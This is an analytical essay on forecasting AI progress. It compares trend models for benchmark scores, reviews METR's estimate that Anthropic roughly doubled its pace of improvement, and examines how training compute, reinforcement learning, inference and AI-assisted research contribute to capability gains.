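Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.5 on 33 of the 37 benchmarks, with an average gain of 19.5 percentage points. The researchers gave Astra a different instruction and one attempt per question instead of eight, but they doubt this affected the results much. The jump was therefore large, though its size in minutes is little more than an informed guess.

The seven years of data gave no warning of this jump. The trend broke upward, whereas people who distrust a long trend usually expect it to level off, as series B did in the example at the start. The jump barely showed in the general index. On the version Lee used, Astra beat the previous record by two points, or less than two months of ordinary progress. A steady composite index can hide a sudden change in one ability, which matters to anyone whose product or risk depends on that ability. One model isn't enough to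 tell whether the no-reasoning horizon will now keep growing faster or return to yearly doublings from a higher level.

### Whether checkable tasks improve faster

Most of the fast rates come from tasks that a program can score, perhaps because developers can also use such tasks for reinforcement learning. METR notes that almost all benchmark tasks can be scored this way, and expects them to be easier for AI than real work in the same field. It also thinks people may tend to build benchmarks for skills that are about to improve, which would make the average measured pace too fast.

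The differences between domains are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it. Progress in self-driving was slow, but self-driving also involves the physical world, and METR's data cover only one company's product. Computer use had very short horizons in 2025 even though software can check many of its tasks. OSWorld, the paper that introduced the original version of that test, traced 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate mouse clicks, a problem unrelated to scoring. Sudoku solutions are very easy to check, yet Astra gained only six points on Sudoku when it couldn't write out its reasoning.

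METR has more direct evidence about the level of ability. Its results page reports that agents' performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic scoring. This drop doesn't establish how fast ability is growing. If human review shortens every model's horizon by the same factor, models reach a given horizon later by a fixed amount of time, but the growth rate is unchanged. If the gap widens from one generation of models to the next, the automatic scores exaggerate the pace as well as the level.

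A good test would therefore give several generations of models the same tasks, score each result both ways, and keep the tasks out of training. The reviewers shouldn't know which model produced which result. If the gap between the two horizons stayed constant over a few years, investors could more confidently apply the software pace to work that is harder to check, after allowing for the delay.

Wider benchmarks could supply part of this evidence. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) introduced a test covering eleven domains, including law, finance and materials science, on which the best model scored 12%. A single result shows only the level of performance, so measuring the pace will require testing later models. The test is also limited to domains where Kan et al. expect frontier AI to earn the most, which leaves out government, real estate and insurance. METR noted in 2025 that the benchmarks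 it compared cover hardly any of the skills needed for management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States.

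## Steady trend, one-off jump or acceleration

When a new model scores well above the trend line, forecasters can interpret the score as a lucky measurement, a one-time gain or the start of a faster pace. All three interpretations imply the same level of AI capability today but lead to very different forecasts for next year. Epoch AI compared them using industry-wide data up to April 2026. In November, METR examined the same question for Anthropic's models, and people still dispute the answer.

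### Four shapes that look alike

If y is Epoch AI's index or the logarithm of METR's time horizon, steady progress is a straight line, y = a + bt, where t is time and b is the pace. Progress can depart from that line in several ways.

- In a jump, y rises once by a fixed amount at some date T, and the pace stays at b.
- In a change of slope, the pace is higher after T, so that y = a + bt + k(t − T) from then on.
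- In continuous acceleration, the pace keeps rising, as in y = a + bt + ct².

Suppose an index has been rising by one point a month. In the table, the jump adds six points just after month 12, the change of slope doubles the pace from month 12, and the accelerating curve is t + t²/54, where t is the time in months.

| Month | 6 | 12 | 15 | 18 | 24 | 36 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady trend | 6 | 12 | 15 | 18 | 24 | 36 | 60 |
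| Jump | 6 | 12 | 21 | 24 | 30 | 42 | 66 |
| Change of slope | 6 | 12 | 18 | 24 | 36 | 60 | 108 |
| Continuous acceleration | 7 | 15 | 19 | 24 | 35 | 60 | 127 |

At month 18, every scenario except the steady trend gives a reading of 24. The jump and the change of slope separate clearly only around month 24, a year after the break. The change of slope and the continuous acceleration stay within three points of each other for the first three years, and three points is about the error on a single Epoch AI score. By month 60 they differ by 19 points.

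A dozen record-setting models are rarely enough to distinguish between a steady trend, a one-off jump and an acceleration, because only a few of them come after the break. If each score may be off by three points, three models spread evenly over six months give the new slope to within about 8 points a year. That is precise enough to detect a doubling from 14 points a year to 28, but not an increase to 21.

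Even this assumes that the analyst knew the date of the break in advance. When Anthropic published its first score for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it tried two dates for the break. The pace had risen 1.86-fold if the faster period began with Claude Opus 4.5, and 4.28-fold if it began with Claude Opus 4.6, released about ten weeks later.

### Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves

In its April 2026 study, Epoch AI fitted eight curves to four measures of capability. The measures were Epoch's own index, extended back to GPT-3.5 in March 2022; the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon; a combination of several mathematics benchmarks; and a measure from WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models write code for classification problems.

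| Curve | What it implies about the pace |
|---|---|
| One straight line | constant |
| Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models | constant for each type, with a possible jump between them |
| Straight line with at most one break | constant, or constant before and after a date chosen from the data |
| Logarithmic | rises, but more and more slowly |
| Quadratic | rises by the same amount every year |
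| Power law | rises as a power of time |
| Exponential | rises exponentially |
| Hyperbolic | becomes infinite at a fixed date |

A flexible curve can fit past data closely and still forecast badly, so Epoch AI tested the curves on data not used to fit them. For its index, it first fitted each curve to the scores of models released up to June 2024 and predicted the later scores. It then added models one at a time, refitting the curves and predicting again after each, until it ran out of data. Before looking at the results, it chose the error over the following six months as its main measure of accuracy.

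Epoch AI also tested whether the ranking of the curves was stable. It repeated the comparison with one model left out at a time, and treated a curve as a serious alternative if it beat the top-ranked curve in at least 5% of these trials. The broad conclusions were the same across four versions of the data, including one with only record-setting models and one with all the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

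Separate trend lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best on Epoch AI's index, METR's time horizon and the mathematics measure. The line for reasoning models started higher and was roughly two to three times as steep, so the 2024 break was both a jump and an acceleration.

On each of those three measures, however, several of the curves that keep bending upwards also predicted well, from the mild logarithmic curve to the hyperbola, and Epoch AI concluded that it could not determine a precise growth rate. Their forecasts differ little over six months but enormously over five years, so the study supports a faster pace since 2024 but does not show whether the pace is still rising.

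The winning curve also relies on data that no forecaster had in the summer of 2024, when there were no reasoning models to fit a line to. Separate lines describe that break well after it has happened, but they can't be used to predict the next one.

The cause of the break is hard to isolate too, because developers began using more inference compute, more reinforcement learning and written-out reasoning within the same few months. The date of the break is also uncertain. An earlier estimate by Epoch AI dated a 90% acceleration on its index to April 2024, five months before OpenAI released the first reasoning models, and a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizon to October 2024. The April date may be early partly because of the method, since a fitted line that can change slope but can't jump has to steepen before a jump in the data to reach the higher level in time.

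WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted its results best. Epoch AI suggests this may be because recent reinforcement learning has not concentrated on the benchmark's setting, in which models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before the reasoning era, which may be too little to reveal a break in the trend.

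The three measures that accelerated are not fully independent. Epoch AI's index and the mathematics measure share some benchmarks, and all three lean towards programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers. A program can also check the code written for WeirdML, which did not accelerate, so checkable answers alone don't guarantee acceleration.

### METR's estimate for Anthropic

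METR's assessment of Anthropic concerns a later change, which began around October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times the old rate.

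Between 12 August and 29 October, METR had the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time staff working inside Anthropic. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Anthropic gave METR free tokens but did not pay it. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR did not test the unreleased models itself, so its estimate depends on Anthropic's own scores. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, which gave it a financial interest in how its progress looked.

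METR controlled its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could remove any nonpublic information. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had "multiple plausible interpretations". The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts, which leaves outsiders with one main series of numbers to check.

That series is the AECI, Anthropic's in-house version of the ECI. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* explains that it uses Epoch AI's method but adds results from the company's internal benchmarks. METR found that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The new trend is about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier pace of about 15.

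The interval covers only the error in each model's score. Brinsa reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, and that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. METR got 1.4 when it included models from all developers. To explain the lower figure, it suggested that the analysis may have understated Anthropic's earlier scores or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

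A ratio of 1.1 would mean almost no change of pace, and one of 2.9 almost a tripling. The published scores aren't enough to tell which is right, so METR's judgement of "around twice" depends heavily on evidence that only METR and Anthropic have seen. One further public clue is Brinsa's report that METR used figures from the private version of Anthropic's August risk report to calculate that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold by mid-July.

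The ratio also depends on the period before the break. Anthropic progressed relatively slowly before late 2025, and a slow baseline makes ordinary progress afterwards look like a speed-up. If the company's normal pace was 18 points a year rather than 15, a current pace of 29 is 1.6 times the old one.

### A jump with Mythos

Claude Mythos Preview, released to selected organisations in April 2026, scored so far above Anthropic's earlier models that some people saw a one-time jump rather than a faster trend. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, written soon afterwards, noted that on Anthropic's index the model looked like six months of progress in two. Todd considered four explanations:

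- a fluke, or Anthropic catching up after lagging behind
- an unusually large increase in training compute
- general skills in planning and correcting errors, which would keep speeding up progress on long tasks
- faster research with the help of AI.

Todd thought the first two most plausible and concluded that it was too early to tell.

Revenue growth also seemed to be accelerating. Todd estimated that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and an annualized 8-fold in early 2026. But OpenAI was growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, so the total would grow faster as Anthropic's share rose, even if neither company sped up. The same can happen to an industry-wide record of AI capability when a faster-improving laboratory takes the lead.

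Outside analysts had also converted Mythos Preview's score to Epoch AI's scale and found it roughly on trend. Todd took this as a possible conflict between the two indices. A commenter pointed out that both figures came from the same Anthropic data, so the converted score is not an independent check. The results differed because one compared the model with Anthropic's own trend and the other with the industry's, and a company that has been behind can be far above its own trend while still on the industry's.

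Todd proposed watching whether the next one or two major releases were above trend on Epoch AI's index. GPT-5.5 Pro was about two points above trend and Claude Fable 5 about one point, both within the measurement error.

METR could also include unreleased models, dating each by when most Anthropic employees could use it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that anyone looking only at public models can argue for a one-off jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. The unreleased models don't fit that account, and including them raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9. METR argues that these newer models make a lasting change more plausible than a single jump.

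A jump and a change of slope can also occur together. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart with a jump at Mythos and found a good fit with a later slope 1.63 times the earlier one. Starting the new slope ten weeks later, to allow time for a better model to affect research, gave a ratio of 1.69. In both versions the pace has risen, but by less than in METR's main estimate.

These refits depend on very few independent observations. Two of the unreleased models on METR's chart share dates with public ones and differ from them by only 1.6 to 1.7 points, so dprkay thinks they are other versions of those public models. dprkay also warns that the error bars are so wide that the whole pattern could be noise.

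Newer scores allow a rough test. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published on 4 December by Anthropic's chief science officer, includes a chart of the company's models, three of them unreleased. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that Claude Fable 5 has an AECI score of 169.9, Claude Fable 5.2 179.4, and the strongest unreleased model, dated November, 186.3. That model came after METR's access had ended.

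The table gives the score expected in November under each reading, starting from Claude Fable 5, whose score already includes any jump at Mythos. Claude Fable 5 came out in June, but the unreleased model is dated from its internal use, which is earlier than a release date would be. To allow generously for this difference, the last column dates Claude Fable 5 from April, when Mythos Preview appeared.

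| Reading | Points a year after the jump | Expected score, counting from June | Expected score, counting from April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jump only | 15 | 176 | 179 |
| Jump and steeper slope (dprkay) | 25 | 180 | 184 |
| METR's faster trend | 29 | 182 | 187 |

Counting from June, the public Claude Fable 5.2 is about three points above the jump-only line if we use its November release date, and about six points above if we use September, the date in 机器之心's article. The expected error between two scores is roughly four points, so the public models' scores aren't enough to tell whether there was only a jump. The unreleased model is seven to ten points above the line, which is hard to explain by that error, so a jump alone is unlikely. But the test can't distinguish dprkay's slope from METR's, because their predicted scores differ by only two or three points.

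The unreleased model does not by itself suggest a further speed-up. Lifland (2026) notes in *Seth Lifland's Shortform* that the model's lead over Claude Fable 5.2 is about the same as the gap between Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 5.5. A commenter calculated that an Opus model improving at that pace would have reached 185 by mid-November, close to the actual 186.3.

### One speed-up per laboratory

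nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running page of posts begun in 2024, accepts that Anthropic's pace roughly doubled but questions whether this is new for the industry. On this account, the break of 2024 was mainly OpenAI's. Anthropic went through a similar doubling more than a year later, perhaps because it adopted large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning later. Each laboratory has then sped up once, and the frontier has not sped up twice.

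Scores on Epoch AI's index are consistent with this.

| Company | From | To | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | o1-mini, September 2024 | GPT-5, August 2025 | 15 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5, August 2025 | GPT-5.5 Pro, April 2026 | 16 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | 13 |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | 23 |

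OpenAI's pace hardly changed, while Anthropic's rose by a factor of about 1.8. The comparison is approximate because the score for Claude Sonnet 4.5 comes from an older version of the index and the last row includes the jump at Mythos. Still, the difference between the two companies explains how METR could find a doubling at Anthropic while Epoch AI's industry-wide records stayed close to a straight line until September.

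If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic's new pace should stay roughly constant, as OpenAI's did after 2024. If AI's contribution to research is now driving progress, the pace should keep rising. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) takes METR's report as evidence that AI's contribution is driving progress, but she had not seen the redacted reasons behind the report.

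### Private benchmarks and training compute

Anthropic chooses the internal benchmarks in the AECI and could, even unintentionally, train its models towards them. Todd's best guess was that the index contains more coding and agent tasks than Epoch AI's, which would favour the abilities Anthropic concentrates on. Private benchmarks could exaggerate the acceleration in Anthropic's scores but can't fully explain it, since those scores also began rising faster on Epoch AI's index. METR notes that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, which makes the newest scores less precise.

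The argument about training compute is that Anthropic may have brought future gains forward with one unusually large increase in compute. Mythos Preview cost users about five times as much as the company's earlier models, so Todd inferred that it might be about five times as large. A company can't easily repeat such a large increase every few months, so the pace of progress should then fall back.

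METR replied that it was confident faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, but it published no figures to support this. As dprkay observes, the statement may apply only to the change in slope, in which case one large training run could still have caused a jump.

Later disclosures make a purely compute-driven speed-up less likely. 机器之心 quotes Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, as saying that most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in training, and often far less. These include models that advanced the frontier. But McCandlish did not say whether Mythos Preview was an exception.

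Kaplan's chart of pretraining loss adds some evidence from outside the benchmarks. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and a lower loss means better predictions. Anthropic's loss was 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026. It stayed at 0.250 for Claude Fable 5 in June, then fell to 0.237 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 0.225 for the unreleased November model. The loss fell by 0.029 in the 14 months before Mythos Preview and 0.025 in the seven months after it. This fits an acceleration better than a one-off jump, after which the loss would have gone back to falling at its earlier, slower pace.

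Loss is a poor measure of how much AI progress has sped up. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet have the same loss but differ by 10.5 points on the AECI, because pretraining loss doesn't capture the gains from later reinforcement learning. 机器之心 also cites a METR analysis of 24 November, which found that OpenAI's loss had been falling roughly four to ten times faster since early 2026, without a comparable acceleration on the ECI.

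Scores from new models will only slowly distinguish between the remaining interpretations. Paces of 25 and 29 points a year differ by only four points after a year, which is about the error in the difference between two scores. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks. At 29 points a year, six weeks of progress is a little over three points, so the delay alone could make a continuing fast trend look like a slower one.

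## What produces the gains and how long each source can last

AI companies can improve a model by using more computation to train it, by giving reinforcement learning a larger share of that computation, or by letting the model compute for longer on each task. They can also find more efficient methods and use AI to speed up research. Some of these sources will run out sooner than others, and a trend line fitted to test scores can't show which ones produced the gains.

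### Training compute and chip supply

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a company uses to train a model. With more compute, the company can train a larger model on more data, which makes the model better at predicting text. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of four- to sixfold.

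Chip supply is growing more slowly than it did in 2023. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024, or grown 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. In 2023 it grew roughly sixfold, as companies rushed to buy Nvidia's new H100 chip after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the apparent slowdown isn't statistically significant and may reflect a lull between generations of chips. Nvidia had recorded no sales of its next generation, Rubin, by the quarter that ended in July 2026.

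A company's computing power can grow faster than the industry's for a while if the company takes a larger share of the chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's total tripled in 2025. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* gives a more recent figure of 2.6-fold annual growth for the world's total. If a company with a tenth of that total kept growing fourfold a year while the total grew 2.6-fold, it would have half of the total in just under four years and could not outgrow it for much longer.

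Chip supply depends on a few stages of manufacturing. A March 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* identifies advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, rather than processors, as the bottlenecks of 2025. Supply can still grow quickly. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, the total computing power of Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, the AI chips it makes with Google, doubled, while the number of chips rose by about 65%. Epoch AI's *Epoch impact report 2025* describes an analysis that found potential bottlenecks in compute, power and data up to 2030 could probably be overcome. Chip supply is therefore more likely to slow progress gradually than to stop it.

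Training compute is only a loose guide to capability. The largest training run known to Epoch AI, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Most Claude models released in 2026 used less than a fifth of that, if McCandlish's account is right, and some of them advanced the frontier. Much of the recent improvement must come from something other than the size of the final training run.

### The reinforcement-learning catch-up

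Reinforcement learning was a very small part of training when the first reasoning models appeared, so companies could increase it greatly without spending much more overall. OpenAI used ten times as much compute to train o3 as it had for o1, released four months earlier. Epoch AI's 2025 analysis, *How far can reasoning models scale?*, concludes that the tenfold figure almost certainly refers to the reasoning stage alone.

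Reinforcement learning can't keep growing this fast, because it soon takes up a large part of the training budget. If it starts at 1% of the budget and grows tenfold every four months, while the budget grows fourfold a year, it would take up the entire budget in about ten months.

| Month | Reinforcement learning | Whole training budget | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 | 1% |
| 4 | 10 | 159 | 6% |
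| 8 | 100 | 252 | 40% |
| 12 | 1,000 | 400 | impossible |

After about eight months, reinforcement learning can't grow much faster than the budget. Early results suggest that each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning improves scores by roughly the same amount. The company in the example would go from three tenfold increases a year to 0.6, so this source of progress would slow to a fifth of its former pace. If reinforcement learning started at 0.1% of the budget instead of 1%, the slowdown would come only about five months later.

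It is uncertain how much developers initially spent on reinforcement learning relative to pretraining. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, spent about $1 million on reinforcement learning for its R1 model, or 20% of the cost of pretraining. Nvidia spent less than 1% on a model with similar scores, but it had first trained that model on reasoning written by R1. Reinforcement learning also uses chips less efficiently than pretraining, so it can fill a company's data centres sooner than a count of operations suggests. In its cost estimates, Epoch AI assumes that reinforcement learning gets 5 to 20% of a chip's peak speed, compared with 15 to 35% for pretraining.

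The boost could end even earlier if companies struggle to write enough difficult tasks that a program can score. David Rein of METR was more hopeful about fields other than software in AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, a podcast interview from September 2025. He expects that extending the methods that work for software to those fields could be largely a matter of commercial effort, if the methods are general.

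### The slowdown expected in 2026

Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and other laboratories said in early 2025 that they could keep scaling reinforcement learning at that rate for no more than one to two years. In line with that limit, the LessWrong post that put growth in time horizons at tenfold a year gave a slowdown in 2026 or 2027 as its best guess in early 2026. One projection in the post had doubling times lengthening from 3.5 months back to 7 by the end of 2026, but the author allowed that progress could speed up instead.

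The boost would have had permanent effects even if it had ended on schedule. After two years of doubling every 3.5 months instead of every 7, time horizons are about ten times longer than they would otherwise have been, which is equivalent to two extra years of progress at the slower pace.

METR's time horizons can't test the prediction well because its measurements have been unreliable since April. In November, Kinniment and colleagues still wrote that AI capabilities were getting harder to measure. Epoch AI's index offers a rougher test. The table covers the eleven months from GPT-5.2 Pro, released in December 2025, to Claude Fable 5.2, and converts doublings into points at the old rate of five per doubling.

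| Scenario | Doublings | Expected gain on the index |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 months throughout | 3.1 | 16 points |
| Gradual return to 7 months by the end of 2026 | 2.5 | 12 points |
| 7 months throughout | 1.6 | 8 points |

The index rose by 19 points over that period, or about 16 if Epoch AI's change of method inflated the last score by three. Neither figure fits easily with an immediate return to the seven-month pace. A gradual slowdown is still possible, because the difference between two scores may be off by about four points, but the data show no sign of one. METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before is also evidence against a slowdown.

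The argument about reinforcement learning may still have been right. It implies a slowdown in overall progress only if no other source speeds up, and pretraining probably did. *RL Environments and RL for Science*, a report from the chip and AI research firm SemiAnalysis, says that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, so for 18 months all of its gains came from later stages of training. OpenAI then fixed its problems with pretraining and could improve both pretraining and the later stages again. The faster fall in pretraining loss at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 fits this account. Outsiders don't know how the laboratories divide their compute, so they can't tell whether reinforcement learning has already reached its limit.

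### Longer reasoning and more attempts

Inference compute raises scores in two main ways. A model can reason for longer, trying several approaches and correcting mistakes, or it can make several attempts at the task. If an agent has a 30% chance of completing a task, four independent attempts give a 76% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.7⁴). Repeated attempts help only if a person or program can recognise the successful one. They also help less in practice than this formula implies, because an agent that fails a task once tends to fail it again, as Nguyen and Fithian found when they analysed repeated runs.

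The philosopher Toby Ord argues that much of the benefit of reinforcement learning comes from teaching models to make good use of longer reasoning, so customers pay for the gains every time they use the model. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) describes his evidence, OpenAI's results for o1 on a mathematics contest. Using 100 times more inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times more reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, matching the gain from 100 times more inference would take 10,000 times more reinforcement learning.

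Epoch AI accepts that raising a score often takes less compute through inference than through reinforcement learning, but doubts that the difference is as large as claimed. OpenAI's chart has few points and no numbers on its horizontal axis, and in smaller experiments a better algorithm more than doubled the gains from reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning also lets models solve some tasks that no amount of extra reasoning would have solved before.

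A small gain can require about twice as much money or twice as many tokens. On a coding test run by the software company Cursor, Claude Fable 5 at its maximum reasoning setting scored 70.5% at $17.32 per task, while Claude Opus 5 scored 70% at $8.23, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, a DeepLearning.AI newsletter article. An earlier article, *Claude Does More With Fewer Tokens*, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 used a little over twice as many tokens at high effort as at medium effort and gained about four percentage points on SWE-bench Verified.

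The cost of reaching a fixed score falls quickly, however. In April 2025, o4-mini needed some 43 million tokens to answer about 27% of FrontierMath correctly, and in December GPT-5.2 needed 5 million. GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell only about threefold in eight months, or roughly fivefold a year. Epoch AI estimates that such costs generally fall five- to tenfold a year. At the tenfold rate, a task that costs $50,000 when AI first manages it would cost $500 two years later. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks may overstate the abilities of the small, cheap models responsible for much of this decline.

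Raising the reasoning budget gives a one-time improvement at a given level of technology, and repeating it requires either cheaper computation or customers who will pay more. Better hardware is helping for now. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, nearly twice as much as its raw computing power. Running agents also depends on memory and communication between chips, so counting arithmetic operations misses part of the improvement.

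### Better methods

Better algorithms and data allow a company to train an equally capable model with less compute. Epoch AI compared models' capabilities with their training compute and estimated that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of about six each year. Another of its estimates, in the review of 2025, is a factor of about three. The gap between the two estimates is a reasonable guide to the uncertainty.

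If training compute grows fivefold a year and methods become six times as efficient, the combined effect is like using 30 times as much compute with unchanged methods. Measured in logarithms, methods supply 53% of that growth. With the threefold estimate for methods, the combined growth is 15-fold and methods supply 41%, so compute and methods have contributed roughly equally under either estimate.

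The split is hard to estimate because the leading companies increased their compute and improved their methods at the same time. The sixfold estimate also covers models only up to November 2025, before most of the recent gains. Researchers need compute to test new methods, so a shortage of chips would probably slow the discovery of better methods as well as the training of larger models.

### AI that designs experiments

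AI can already do much of the programming in AI research. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested whether it can also choose good experiments. They gave 20 models eight research problems, such as selecting training data for a language model. The tested model described each experiment in words, and the same coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8, carried it out every time and reported the results. This kept differences in programming skill out of the comparison. Each run had up to 40 hours of computation on one H100 chip.

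At least two experts, out of 24 in all, worked on each problem under the same conditions, and Jaffe and Sherburn used the best attempt as the standard. They compared how much computation the experts and the models needed to reach the same score. If an expert takes 40 hours and a model takes 20, the model is twice as efficient.

Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). An average run cost $282 with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with an expert. Frontier efficiency has doubled every 3.0 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. The interval for the recent doubling time is 1.7 to 5.0 months, so the speed-up is more certain than its exact size.

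The quality of the final results has doubled every 14.6 months, with no significant change of pace, while savings in computation have doubled every three months. Both can be true because progress on a research problem usually gets harder as the work goes on. Late in a run, an expert may need many hours for a small improvement, so a model that is only slightly better can reach the same score in half the time.

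The problems also suited AI in some respects. Scoring usually took less than ten minutes, and the models did not have to decide which problem was worth solving. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four of the problems, the efficiency of Claude Opus 5 fell by about half, though with so few problems the drop was not statistically significant. They also classified 540 of the models' final submissions by originality. Most of the stronger ones combined or adapted published techniques. None contained a component new to the literature, and neither did any of the experts' submissions.

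### Feedback and bottlenecks

If AI speeds up AI research, better models arrive sooner and speed up research further. Progress accelerates by itself only if each improvement helps research enough to make up for the next improvement being harder to find. In an economic model by Cunningham and colleagues, which Jaffe and Sherburn use, this requires each additional point on Epoch AI's index to increase effective research effort by about 17%. Reported productivity gains imply an increase of only about 9% per point.

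TasteVal adds an effect that this estimate leaves out. On its recent trend, each point on the index makes experimental computation about 16% more productive. Whether the resulting feedback would sustain itself depends heavily on how much human work remains. If AI directed every experiment and no research money went to people, the feedback would sustain itself under most of the assumptions Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible. If a third of the money still went to human researchers, it would sustain itself under only about half of those assumptions, and under none once experiments took more than about 30% of spending.

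Thomas Kwa has modelled the effect of that remaining work. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa assumes that researchers once spent half their time coding and that AI has sped up nothing else. In the simplest version of the model, research output is

output = code^0.5 × other work^0.5

Eight times as much code then raises a researcher's output by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. This factor changes little if code is a better or worse substitute for other work than assumed, as the table shows.

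| Code and other work | Speed-up per hour of coding | Time now spent coding | Researcher's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard to substitute | 23-fold | 17% | 2.7-fold |
| Simplest version | 8-fold | 50% | 2.8-fold |
| Nearly interchangeable | 4-fold | almost 100% | 4-fold |

If researchers needed code and other work in fixed proportions, even instant coding could at most double both their research output and the amount of code they produce, by freeing the half of their time that coding used to take. Code output rose eightfold, so the proportions are not fixed, provided that the new code is as useful as the old.

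That condition is doubtful. In an earlier METR experiment, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as much code per task when they could use AI. If we adjust for this by dividing the eightfold rise by a middle value of 1.8, the estimated gain in a researcher's output falls to 2.1-fold. People also write programs they wouldn't have bothered with before. One of Kwa's METR colleagues thinks the increase in useful code may be closer to 2.5-fold, which would make researchers only 1.6 times as productive. Kwa's own central estimate is about 2.5 times.

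Research also needs compute, which AI assistance does not directly supply. Kwa uses a rule of thumb that, with compute fixed, the overall pace of research rises with researchers' productivity to the power 0.55. By this rule, a 2.8-fold gain in productivity makes research about 1.8 times as fast, and doubling the pace takes a 3.5-fold gain. Anthropic stated in April 2026 that AI was still well short of doubling the pace of its progress.

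Judging what to work on may be the hardest part to automate. In Anthropic's TASTE test, models choose between pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Anthropic estimates that human researchers would agree with the test's answers 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5's choices matched those answers 60% of the time at maximum effort and 48% at low effort, while guessing would give 50%. Newsroom America reports that models had to design new AI evaluations in METR's November tests, and that METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

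TasteVal weakens the bottleneck argument for one kind of work outside coding, designing experiments with quick and clear results. The argument still looks strong for choosing research problems. AI assistance can therefore keep raising the pace of progress for some time without making it accelerate indefinitely. If the shift to self-sustaining feedback comes, it may depend on the last tasks that people still do.

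### Which inputs are visible in advance

Chip supply gives the earliest warning. Nvidia and Broadcom report their sales every quarter, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* allows for several months between Nvidia selling chips and OpenAI having access to them. Large data centres are hard to hide, and Epoch AI's tracking shows that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

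The other inputs are much harder to observe. Companies rarely disclose how much reinforcement learning they use, and outsiders may notice a new training method only when a model beats the trend. They can measure the cost of inference once a model is on sale, but not before. Figures on AI-assisted research appear irregularly and mostly measure how much researchers use AI. For instance, Epoch AI found that OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents had recently been doubling about every month, but that doesn't show how much faster their research was going.

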